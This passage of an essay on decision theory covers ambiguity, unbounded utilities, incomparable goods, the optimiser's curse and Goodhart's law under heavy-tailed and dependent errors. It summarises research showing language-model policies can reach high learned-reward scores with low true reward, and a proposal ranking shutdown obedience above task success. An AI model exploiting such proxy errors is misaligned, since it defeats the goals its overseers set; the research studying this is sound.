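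Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second implies that it is above one third.

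Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed a rule that fits these preferences. The chooser considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each action's expected utility under every one, and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule favours red over black because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It favours "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" because their lowest chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

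Suppose the prior chance that a programme works could be anything from 5 to 20 per cent. After a large rise, adopting it is worth between 1.7 and 5 months. The lower figure is below 3, so the head keeps the present scheme. If she used the middle of the range, 12.5 per cent, she would expect 3.6 months and adopt the programme.

A defender of the benchmark can answer that φ is a single distribution by definition. The urn is then an ordinary gamble, and if the evidence gives no reason to favour black or yellow, each has a probability of one third and the Ellsberg preferences have no basis. This answer assumes that there is always one distribution that fits the evidence best. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility repeats a case from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to believe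 that the next item has one correct probability of being toothpaste. If it has none, the problem is less with averaging than with which distribution to use, and the ideal distribution may have to be a set of distributions.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value can depend on outcomes that are almost certain not to happen. If the head's list included a fourth programme with a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 10 million, and otherwise worth nothing, its expected value would be 10. The benchmark would therefore rank it above F, whose expected value is 1.2. If utilities have no upper limit, a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability.

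Some unbounded gambles have no expected value. In the *Pasadena game*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. In that order the terms add up to about 0.69, but rearranging them can produce any total. The *Altadena game* pays one dollar more in every case, so it is better, yet it has no expected value either. Mark Colyvan's solution is to average the difference between the two games in each state, which gives exactly one dollar. This method would suit the shortfall well, since the shortfall is already a difference.

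Colyvan's method doesn't help with the programme that has one chance in a million, but a limit on V would. If nothing can be worth more than 1,000, that chance adds at most 0.001 to the expected value. Neth mentions problems in decision-making under uncertainty as a reason to reject unbounded utilities. The drawback of a limit is that once things are very good, even a huge further improvement can add almost nothing.

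Another proposal, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But small risks can accumulate. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each journey ignores a chance of about 5 per cent over 50,000 journeys.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give up Continuity for the opposite reason. They want an AI system to rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task, and no finite utilities can express that. They use a *lexical* ordering, in which the lower-ranked value matters only when options tie on the higher one. This makes tiny probabilities more troublesome, since the slightest difference in the chance of obeying would outweigh everything else.

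### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness may be the least plausible of the axioms. Someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the priesthood may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher army salary would settle the matter, and usually it doesn't.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked, with one option better than another only if every function in the set agrees. The set no longer singles out a benchmark action. Suppose a head teacher cares about both reading skill and enjoyment, and two ways of weighing them are acceptable. The first gives phonics lessons 10, a mixed course 7 and story reading 0. The second gives them 0, 7 and 10. Isaac Levi's rule permits only options that are best on at least one weighting, so it excludes the mixed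 course. Aumann's rule permits any option that no single alternative beats on every weighting, so it allows all three.

The mixed course does best if the head treats the weighting as one more unknown fact. With both weightings equally likely and on a common scale, phonics and stories each have an expected value of 5, and the mixed course has 7. This approach doesn't change the benchmark, since φ can include uncertainty about what matters. But it works only if there is a fact about which weighting is right. Otherwise, the equal probabilities are just a third weighting that the head has made up.

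A weaker requirement is that a person's preferences could be completed without contradicting any she already has. According to the encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, a utility function then still exists but is no longer unique, so V and the shortfall depend on how one completes the preferences. Benavoli and colleagues point out a practical danger in requiring an answer. People who supply training data for language models often have to say which of two replies is better. Someone who finds the replies incomparable may choose at random and choose differently next time, and a system trained on her choices will model her as irrational.

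### Is the cautious head making a mistake?

The head who picked D over F may have had a good reason that the scale left out. If any result below the present one would close the school, a programme's true value is 1 when it scores at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. D then has an expected true value of 1 and F about 0.94, so D is the benchmark action. The shortfall of 0.7 was measured on the original scale, which in that case does not reflect what she values.

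A general dislike of variable results is harder to reconcile with her choice. It is often modelled by the utility function −e^(−cv), where a larger c means more risk aversion. With F's posterior, this makes F as good as a guaranteed value of 1.2 − 0.1c, so she prefers D only if c is above 7. Someone with a c of 7 would turn down a coin toss that might lose her 0.1, however much she could win. Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind in 2000. It implies that anyone who maximises expected utility and would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Rabin's theorem is usually used to argue against explaining caution by a curved utility function, and here it suggests that the head is not maximising expected utility on any plausible scale.

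She may reject expected utility altogether, but the 5th percentile is a poor replacement. A programme with a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe gets the same rating however terrible the catastrophe is. Using the 5th percentile also leads her to make plans that she then abandons. Suppose one option has an 8 per cent chance of losing a month and otherwise gains 10. Its 5th percentile is −1, so she prefers to change nothing. Now suppose a coin is tossed first, and heads gives the school a different scheme that is certain to gain 20 months. If she plans to take the original option on tails, the chance of losing a month is only 4 per cent before the toss. The 5th percentile of that plan is 10, so she adopts it. If the coin then lands tails, the risk is 8 per cent again and she backs out.

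Buchak's rule can reverse plans too, but it counts every outcome, including the worst. With r(p) = p², a programme's value is the average of the worse of two independent draws from its posterior. This is 0.95 for F, 0.06 for N and 0.5 for D, so a head with this fairly strong aversion to risk would choose F, which is also the best choice under the benchmark.

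## What goes wrong when the proxy itself is maximised

A head who ranks programmes F, N and D by their proxy values chooses N. She expects its score of 6 but gets 0.6 on average. The gap of 5.4 is her expected *disappointment*, where disappointment is the predicted value of the chosen action minus its true value. This differs from her shortfall, which is the 0.6 she loses by not choosing F.

Either failure can occur without the other. If N were not on the list, the head would take F, the best choice available, and would still be disappointed by 0.3 on average because F scores 1.5 and is worth 1.2. The cautious head who takes D is never disappointed, since she knows exactly what D is worth, but she falls short by 0.7. The Columbia blog post *The optimizer's curse* makes the same distinction, attributing the curse to an overly optimistic estimate of what decisions will bring rather than to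 bad decisions.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose that every proxy value is unbiased. Let â be the action with the highest proxy value and a° the action with the highest true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only three facts:

1. U(â) ≥ U(a°), because â has the highest score.
2. E[U(a°) | V] = V(a°), because the scores are unbiased.
3. V(a°) ≥ V(â), because a° is truly the best.

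Together they give E[U(â) | V] ≥ V(a°) ≥ E[V(â) | V]. On average, the winner's score is therefore at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if there is any chance that another action outscores the best one. The proof holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and whether or not the errors are independent.

An unbiased score is right on average for any programme that the head names in advance. But she is more likely to choose a programme when its score is too high, so the scores of the programmes she chooses overstate their value on average. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) point out in *Inference on Winners* that if a government adopts the treatment that did best in an experiment, follow-up trials will be systematically disappointing. When they reanalysed an experiment on offers to match charitable donations, their corrected estimate for the best treatment was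 below the conventional confidence interval.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased and independent, with normal errors of variance 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment, even though no other choice would have been better. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

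The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler tested this with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but printed the wrong disappointment figures. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 for Δ = 2. They attributed the error to their simulation model. The original figures match what one gets by subtracting the true value of the *best* option from the winning estimate, instead of the true value of the option *chosen*. For Δ = 1, the best option is chosen only 73 per cent of the time, and the wrong choices lower the average true value obtained by 0.32, which accounts for the difference. This loss isn't a shortfall against the benchmark, because the benchmark chooser doesn't know which option is best either.

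Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high three times in four, and the average disappointment is 0.5. If the errors are always the same, the winning estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average disappointment is zero. If they are always opposite, the winning estimate is always 1 too high. Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation to be usual in practice. For example, a company comparing ways to develop an oil field will probably use the same estimate of the amount of oil for all of them.

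### Unbiased given what?

An unbiased proxy gives programmes that are truly worth 2 an average score of 2. But the head sees only the scores, so she wants to know what programmes that scored 2 are truly worth on average. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors also have variance 1, that average is 1. Smith and Winkler called this an issue of "proper conditioning". The chooser knows only the estimates when she decides, so her predictions should be unbiased given the estimates.

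No imperfect proxy with finite variance can be unbiased in both senses. If E[U | V] = V, then multiplying by V and averaging gives E[UV] = E[V²]. If E[V | U] = U, the same step gives E[UV] = E[U²]. It follows that

E[(U − V)²] = E[U²] − 2E[UV] + E[V²] = 0,

so the error is always zero. Posterior means are therefore biased in the first sense. In the example, a programme truly worth 2 receives a posterior mean of only 1 on average. A head who uses posterior means will underrate outstanding programmes, but she has no way of telling from the scores which ones they are.

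If the head predicts that whichever programme she chooses will be worth its posterior mean, her expected disappointment is zero, even if she always picks the programme with the highest posterior mean. This follows from the first step of the optimality proof, which shows that the actions any rule picks from the proxy values alone are worth, on average, exactly their posterior means. Provided that φ is right and the choice depends on nothing outside U, the adjusted estimates therefore don't have the same problem as the originals, contrary to what the commenter on Muehlhauser's post suspected. But suppose a publisher knows how good its programmes are and quietly discounts the worse ones. If the discount influences the head's choice but she leaves it out of her observations, she will be disappointed again.

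### Disappointed but right

Correcting the predictions often leaves the choice as it was. Suppose the true values of all the programmes are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and every score has an independent normal error with variance σ². Then

f(u, a) = μ + k(u(a) − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here u(a) is the score of action a. The factor k lies between 0 and 1, so each estimate moves towards the common mean, an effect called *shrinkage*. Since k is the same for every programme, the programme with the highest score also has the highest posterior mean, and maximising the proxy is optimal.

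With three programmes, μ = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the scores have variance 2 and the highest score averages about 1.20. The true value of the programme with that score averages half of that, 0.60. The head who believes the scores is therefore disappointed by 0.60 on average, but her shortfall is zero. She also does much better than a head who chooses at random, who averages 0.

Some ways of removing disappointment make the choice worse. Andrews and colleagues discuss *sample splitting*, which means choosing with one part of the data and evaluating the winner with the rest. The second part had no influence on the choice, so its estimate of the winner is unbiased, which removes all the disappointment. But if the head chooses using half the data, the error variance doubles, and the expected true value of her choice falls from 0.60 to 0.49, a shortfall of 0.11. Andrews and colleagues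 developed better estimators, but their stated aim was to evaluate a chosen policy, not to improve the rule that chose it.

The result also holds without normality if every action has the same curve of expected true value against proxy value, the curve always rises, and other actions' scores don't affect it. If the error is independent of the true value and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution, the curve never falls. But all the actions must have the same prior. Suppose phonics schemes are worth 1 on average and other schemes 0, with both variances still equal to 1. A phonics scheme that scores 1.5 then has a posterior mean of 1.25, while a non-phonics scheme that scores 2 has a posterior mean of only 1.

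### Unequal errors

Programmes N and F swap ranks because their errors have different variances. N would have to score more than 12 to be the better choice.

Another comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with two numbers. The first is the true number of coins plus one die roll minus another, and the second is the number of sides on the dice. One box reads "50, 1", so it certainly holds 50 coins. The other nine each hold 45, but their numbers were produced with 20-sided dice and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 15 fewer coins than she expected and 5 fewer than she would have got from the box marked 50.

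She could have suspected this from the numbers alone. The nine readings have a variance of about 72, and the dice by themselves would produce about 67, so there is little sign that the boxes differ in what they hold. A sensible estimate for each box is therefore close to the average reading of 48.6, which is less than 50.

The chooser may not know which errors are large. Suppose half of all trials are careful, with an error variance of 0.25, and half are careless, with an error variance of 25, but their reports look identical. True values again have mean 0 and variance 1. A programme with a very high score may be good, but its trial was probably careless.

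| Score | Probability that the trial was careful | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.18 |
| 6 | almost 0 | 0.23 |

If three programmes score 2, 3 and 4, the benchmark action is to choose the one that scores 2. The proxy maximiser chooses the one that scores 4 and falls short of the benchmark by about 0.65. This happens even though each trial's error is normal and unbiased and the programmes are alike before the trials.

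The AI Safety Camp team calculated a curve of this kind in 2023, drawing the standard deviation of each action's error from an exponential distribution. The expected true value peaked at fairly small positive scores, then fell back towards the mean of the prior. The shape was nearly the same for uniformly and normally distributed true values. The curve does not rise again, as the one in the table does between 4 and 6, because an exponential distribution has no upper limit, so a higher score can always indicate a larger error.

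### Heavy tails

How much a high score should impress the head depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A programme worth 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a programme worth 0 needs an error of 10. A score of 10 is therefore evidence for the better programme only to the extent that an error of 9 is more common than an error of 10.

| Error distribution | How much likelier is a score of 10 if the true value is 1 than if it is 0? | A score of 100? |
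|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | about 13,000 times | about 10⁴³ times |
| Exponential tails, falling as e⁻ˣ | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power-law tails, falling as 1/x⁴ | 1.5 times | 1.04 times |

When errors are normal, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a higher true value. When errors have exponential tails, the evidence stops getting stronger. If true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected true value levels off at 1, and a score of 100 is no better than a score of 10. When errors have power-law tails, the evidence gets weaker as the score rises. An error of 99 is hardly more common than an error of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the programme's true value, and the expected true value falls back towards the prior mean of 0.

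The camp team checked this with a family of distributions in which a *shape parameter* controls the tails. A value of 2 gives the normal distribution, 1 gives exponential tails, and smaller values give heavier tails. Both true values and errors had a standard deviation of 1. In the cases the team plotted, the expected true value rose without limit as the score increased, unless the error's tails were both at least as heavy as exponential ones (a shape parameter of 1 or less) and heavier than the true value's.

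### Errors with several peaks

When the error distribution has more than one *mode*, or peak, a higher score can have a lower expected true value, at ordinary scores as well as extreme ones. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the error has two modes because every score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. As the score increases, expected true value rises, drops by almost 20 around a score of zero, and then rises again.

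The camp team drew a smoother version, which it called "Goodhart's rollercoaster". In this version, the errors came from a mixture of three heavy-tailed distributions, and the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased. A mixture like this could arise if some schools mark generously, some harshly and some accurately. A score just above one of the peaks is then more likely to come from a good programme than a somewhat higher score on the next peak.

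### Choosing from ever more options

The top score tends to rise with the number of options, so the top score from a very long list lies at the far end of these curves. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) model optimisation as conditioning on a score of at least t, with error independent of the true value, and study how E[V | U ≥ t] changes as t grows. They proved two results in a sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

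- If the error's right tail is lighter than exponential, and the true value has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.
- If the error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavier than the true value's by more than a linear factor, the expected true value tends to E[V], the average over all the options.

In the second case, extreme selection does no better than choosing at random.

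The two results differ because the most likely way to reach a high total differs. With normal distributions, each further step up is harder than the last. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 are at least 5 above it. A high total is therefore most likely to combine some true value with some error. With heavy tails, each further step is easier than the last, so nearly all of a high total is most likely to come from just one of the two, usually the error if it has the heavier tail.

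The proof of the second result divides the true values into four ranges. Very low values contribute almost nothing, because they are rare and need an even larger error to pass the threshold t. In the middle range, the error's tail is so flat that passing the threshold doesn't change the distribution of true values. In the next range, a moderately high value would have to coincide with a fairly large error, which is less likely than an enormous error alone. The last range consists of values close to t or above it. These are rare, but each adds about t to the average, so the error's tail has to be heavier than the true value's by more than a linear factor.

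Independence at least guarantees that selecting on the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random. If the error is x, the condition U ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and removing the lower true values can't reduce their average. This holds for every x, so E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]. Thomas and Kwa explain in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that this is why "catastrophic" in their title means getting nothing from optimisation, not an infinitely bad result. They compare it to "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, in which a model trained on a new task loses its ability at an old one but does not become much worse than random at it.

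If the benchmark chooser knows the distributions, she avoids the catastrophe by ignoring the absurdly high scores and taking an action near the top of the curve. A longer list cannot lower her expected true value, since she can ignore the additional options. But it can lead the proxy maximiser to a worse choice, and the proxy maximiser's shortfall then approaches the benchmark chooser's entire gain from having a choice.

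El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked a related question, which was how the proxy and the goal correlate among the top-scoring options as the chooser becomes more selective. They speak of a *weak* Goodhart's law when the correlation goes to about zero, and of a *strong* one when it becomes negative. Their main cases, with independent errors, are these:

| True value | Error | Expected true value as selection tightens |
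|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | rises, then eventually falls |

The negative correlation arises because, when the error has a power-law tail, the average error above a cutoff is proportional to the cutoff. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, errors of at least 10 average 15. Suppose a programme needs a score of 11 to pass. A programme worth 1 then needs an error of at least 10, and its score averages 16 if it passes. A programme worth 0 needs an error of at least 11, and its score averages 16.5 if it passes. Among the programmes that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

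For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective a chooser can safely be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all the options, she shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. To select the top 1 per cent safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995. But the limit varies greatly with the tails. In their plotted example with two power laws, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million. They also ran simulations with log-normal errors in which the expected true value rose, fell and then rose to a new high, although they doubted that the computation was reliable. Thomas and Kwa's second theorem covers this case and implies that any such recovery must eventually fade.

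The correlation among top scorers is a poor guide to whether the chooser should have followed the proxy. When both distributions are normal, this correlation goes to zero while the expected true value rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case *benign* in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, applies the contrast between light and heavy tails to language models trained on a learned estimate of human approval. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model's behaviour. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed, there are always policies with an arbitrarily high estimated reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

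### Errors that depend on the true value

These theorems mostly assume that error and true value are independent. Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that this is false in real life, because ambitious plans are likely to have both larger effects and larger evaluation errors. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called the assumption implausible for most applications. A smile usually indicates a happy person, but it wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people.

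If the proxy's error isn't independent of true value, light tails no longer protect the chooser. Suppose true values are again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for programmes worth more than 1 or less than −1, but for the middling programmes in between it has an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Expected true value then falls from about 0.9 for a programme that scores 2 to about 0.45 for one that scores 3, because nine in ten of the programmes that score 3 are middling ones that had a lucky trial.

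The relationship can even reverse. Majka and El-Mhamdi study true values and errors that are jointly normal with mean 0, where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For large t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume a is greater than b, which means that expected true value rises with the score. If the error varies more than the true value and the two move strongly in opposite directions, expected true value can fall as the score rises. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by 0.25 for every unit of score, and the best choice is the programme with the lowest score.

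In their other main example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is lowest. True values average 1 and cannot go below 0, but strong selection on the proxy drives their average towards 0. In the simplest version, options that score above 100 are worth only about 0.01 on average. With this kind of dependence, the average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection strengthens. The error averages zero and has the same variance for every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options.

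### Two candidate goals

A chooser may have good information about her actions but still be unsure which of two goals to pursue. The likelier goal then serves as the proxy. Armstrong gives an example in which pursuing only the likelier goal is optimal. A robot stands between two squares. One candidate goal gives it 1 point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 point for each turn on the right. The left goal has a probability of 50.1 per cent and the right goal 49.9 per cent, and the robot will never find out which is correct.

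Staying on the left is worth 0.501 points a turn and staying on the right is worth 0.499. Going back and forth is worse than either, because the robot earns nothing while it crosses the middle. So it should go left and stay there, even though this completely neglects a goal almost as likely. A robot that treated the left goal as certain would predict 1 point a turn and earn 0.499 less than that on average, but its shortfall against the benchmark would be zero. Armstrong adds that someone who favours the right goal should accept this policy before anyone knows which goal will turn out likelier, because pursuing the likelier one gives each goal an equal chance and wastes no turns on crossing.

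The answer changes if a compromise is available. In a variant, a third square earns 0.7 points a turn under the left goal and 0.5 under the right. Its expected value is 0.60 points a turn, so a robot that stays on the left square now falls 0.10 short of the best option.

Diminishing returns also favour hedging. Suppose the chooser divides one unit of effort between the two goals, and a goal that receives x yields √x. Putting all the effort into the more likely goal has an expected value of 0.501. The best division gives that goal 50.2 per cent of the effort and has an expected value of 0.707. The chooser gains by hedging even if she cares only about the average, because the first bit of effort on a neglected goal achieves more than the last bit on a favoured one. Armstrong's robot behaves similarly when each further turn on a square earns slightly less than the one before. It keeps returning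 to both squares as long as neither goal has zero probability.

Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has a larger example. There are 1,005 variables people might care about. An agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and a variable that receives x rises to √x. The true value is the mean of the 105 variables people care about.

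An agent that uses the five known variables as its proxy spends 200 on each and raises them to about 14. It predicts a value of 14, but the true value is 0.67 because the other 100 variables stay at zero. An agent that maximises expected true value spends about 67 on each known variable and about 0.67 on each of the others. This raises the known variables to about 8, but the expected true value is 1.17. The first agent's true value is therefore more than 13 below its own prediction and 0.5 below the second agent's expected true value.

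Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", so that they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. An agent that maximises the expected mean invests very little in these, although people may well care about some of them. He argues that the mean is the wrong measure of value if a very low level of any one important variable would ruin the outcome, so he replaces it with the lowest of the 105 variables. When only a few variables are stiff, the agent still gambles that none of them matters. When 40 are stiff, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent invests enough to raise them all. It is still maximising an expected value, but it becomes more cautious because the value function now reflects how bad it would be to neglect one variable.

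Commenters objected that the example omits cases where the agent's own actions change how the variables relate, and that no agent could do the calculation with enough variables. Armstrong replied to the first objection that an agent will behave more conservatively if it expects such changes and includes them in its utility function. He also acknowledges in the post that the agent was given the list of 1,005 variables, all of which people wanted to be high. He leaves open what to do when a variable is missing, or when the agent knows people care about a variable but can't tell whether they want more or less of it.

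## What makes a belief distribution ideal

The examples so far specified the ideal belief distribution. The head knew that one programme in five works, or that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and could calculate the rest. People rarely have such figures for real choices. The AI Safety Camp team's definition of φ requires a well-specified prior and covers both the agent's implicit and explicit knowledge. The team also wanted true values and observations to look to the agent like draws from φ, but found this idea unclear. It left open what makes a prior well specified and whether φ is unique.

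### Chances, degrees of belief and evidence

Philosophers use "probability" in several senses, which can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the head asks how probable it is that programme F is better than the default. In one sense the answer is 1 or 0, since F's true value is a settled fact. In another it is about 94 per cent, because that is how strongly her evidence supports the claim. In a third it is how confident she actually is, which might be only 50 per cent if she had once quarrelled with F's publisher.

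φ could consist of the objective chances with which the world produces true values and scores. Suppose that publishers create programmes by something like a lottery, and one programme in five works. The optimality claim is then an objective fact, because anyone could run the lottery many times and find that no other rule using the same scores has a higher average. It is also close to a tautology. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that gives some prior weight to every computable environment and maximises expected reward. If the real environment is a random draw from AIXI's prior, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward, but they call this result fairly trivial because it is essentially AIXI's definition.

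Most choices do not come with known odds, and past frequencies are an uncertain substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man whose probability of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. The head has the same difficulty with programme N, because the proportion of programmes that work may differ between new programmes, phonics programmes and programmes from its publisher, and N belongs to all three groups.

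Alternatively, φ could be the chooser's own exact degrees of belief. The optimality claim is then a demand of coherence, because a head who has these beliefs and ranks actions by expected value would contradict herself by taking any action but the one she ranks highest. The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the head thinks 40p is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if phonics is the best method, and also for a bet that pays £1 if story reading is, but thinks only 70p is fair for a bet that pays £1 if either is. Someone can sell her the two separate bets for 80p, buy the combined one from her for 70p, and keep 10p whatever happens.

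However, coherence rules out very little. The encyclopedia entry points out that one can coherently give a probability of 0.999 to the claim that a particular sentence rules the universe. A head convinced that low-scoring programmes are best would be right, given her beliefs, to choose the programme with the lowest score. On this reading, the theorem gives nobody else a reason to copy her.

Finally, φ could measure how strongly the total evidence supports each possibility. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends such probabilities. He notes that present evidence may count strongly against a hypothesis even though everyone is irrationally certain of it. The optimality claim is then about what the evidence supports, and a perfectly coherent chooser can be wrong about that. This is probably closest to what people mean by the best choice on the evidence, and it suits the camp team's definition,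 since Williamson equates a person's evidence with what she knows. But his theory needs an initial distribution that measures something like how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation. He declines to say how anyone could measure that, and some philosophers doubt that such probabilities exist.

All these readings give the same probabilities for a fair die. Suppose a publisher makes six versions of a programme and rolls a die to decide which one to send. Version six adds 12 months of progress and the others add nothing. The chance that the head receives version six is 1/6, the evidence supports that outcome to degree 1/6, and if she is rational and knows the chance, she should believe it to degree 1/6. David Lewis called this last requirement the *Principal Principle*. The programme is therefore worth 2 months in expectation, and she should keep her present scheme if it adds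 3 months.

If she then sees a delivery note showing that the version number is even, the probability becomes 1/3 and the programme is worth 4 months. The die was still fair, but she now has what philosophers call *inadmissible* evidence, which is evidence about the outcome but not about its chance. So even when real chances exist, φ must also reflect everything else the chooser knows.

### Demski's dilemma

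In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks defenders of maximising expected value what their distribution represents. They may think that the true utility function is drawn from it, and that it also covers everything that could count as evidence. If they are right, maximising expected value is objectively best, and every form of Goodhart's law disappears, because the distribution already allows for extreme cases and adversaries. Or they may think that the distribution represents their precise subjective uncertainty, which would also justify maximising expected value.

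Demski accepts both justifications but doubts that any system people build will satisfy either. Such a system is a small part of the world it has to model, so its distribution cannot include every possibility. The distribution also won't match its designer's exact beliefs, if she has exact beliefs at all. She can only hope that the system's prior is good enough. Appealing to the evidence does not avoid this problem, since a designer who can't write down her own beliefs will find it at least as hard to write down what all her evidence supports.

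A commenter replied that a designer does not need to foresee every problem, only to specify values that will let the agent recognise a problem when it arises. This makes the task smaller, but the values still have to work correctly in situations nobody has imagined.

### Omniscience

An ideal chooser does not know everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the function that assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood the ultimate expert, whose values override those of any human expert or known chance. If φ were that function, the head who takes F would fall short whenever N happened to be better, about 28 per cent of the time, so the shortfall would measure her luck as well as her judgement.

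Exact updating requires *logical omniscience*, which means knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. If the head has results from four hundred schools in a spreadsheet, φ takes account of their average even if she has never calculated it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe but can only roughly work out what follows. An ideal Bayesian with the same knowledge could work it out exactly. They add that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If φ has to cover such a theory, no computer can represent φ exactly.

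### Calibration

Calibration is easier to check because it concerns a chooser's record. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events he gives a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time in the long run. Demski's version for estimates of value requires that nobody could improve the estimates by raising or lowering all those of a given size.

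A chooser can pass this test while ignoring the proxy. Suppose a head is choosing among the three programmes whose true values and errors all have mean 0 and variance 1. She never looks at the scores, rates each programme at its prior mean of 0, and takes the first in the catalogue. The programmes she rates at 0 are worth 0 on average, so she is calibrated and not systematically disappointed. But the benchmark chooser averages 0.60 by taking the highest score, so she has a shortfall of 0.60. The head who believes the raw scores also takes the highest, so she has no shortfall, but her average disappointment is 0.60.

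The calibrated head's estimates are right on average over all programmes, but φ must also be right on average over the programmes with any particular set of scores. Similarly, if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is as well calibrated as one who predicts every day correctly, but the first forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

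A Bayesian can also be badly calibrated. Suppose a head uses the scores but wrongly believes that their error variance is 0.25 instead of 1. She multiplies each score by 0.8 instead of halving it, so she expects programmes that score 2 to be worth 1.6 on average, when they are worth 1.0. If her prior gives no weight to any other variance, she will never correct this, even if she learns the true value of every programme she adopts. Someone who tracked the bias in past forecasts and adjusted for it would soon lower the forecast for these programmes to 1.0. Demski notes that this kind of adjustment rule is hard to express as a hypothesis about the data, so calibrated learning may not be Bayesian.

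Her mistake doesn't affect her choice among the three programmes, because she shrinks every score by the same factor. But if she can also keep a scheme worth 1.2, she will give it up for a programme that scores 2, and fall short by 0.2.

Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, and thought this had destructive implications for the theory of coherence. According to Oakes (1985), the forecaster's own prior assigns probability one to being well calibrated. The head with the wrong variance is therefore certain that her record will be good. Oakes showed that no prior can guarantee calibration in every possible outcome. For example, if it rains on exactly the days when the forecaster puts the chance below 50 per cent, the forecasts will always be badly calibrated.

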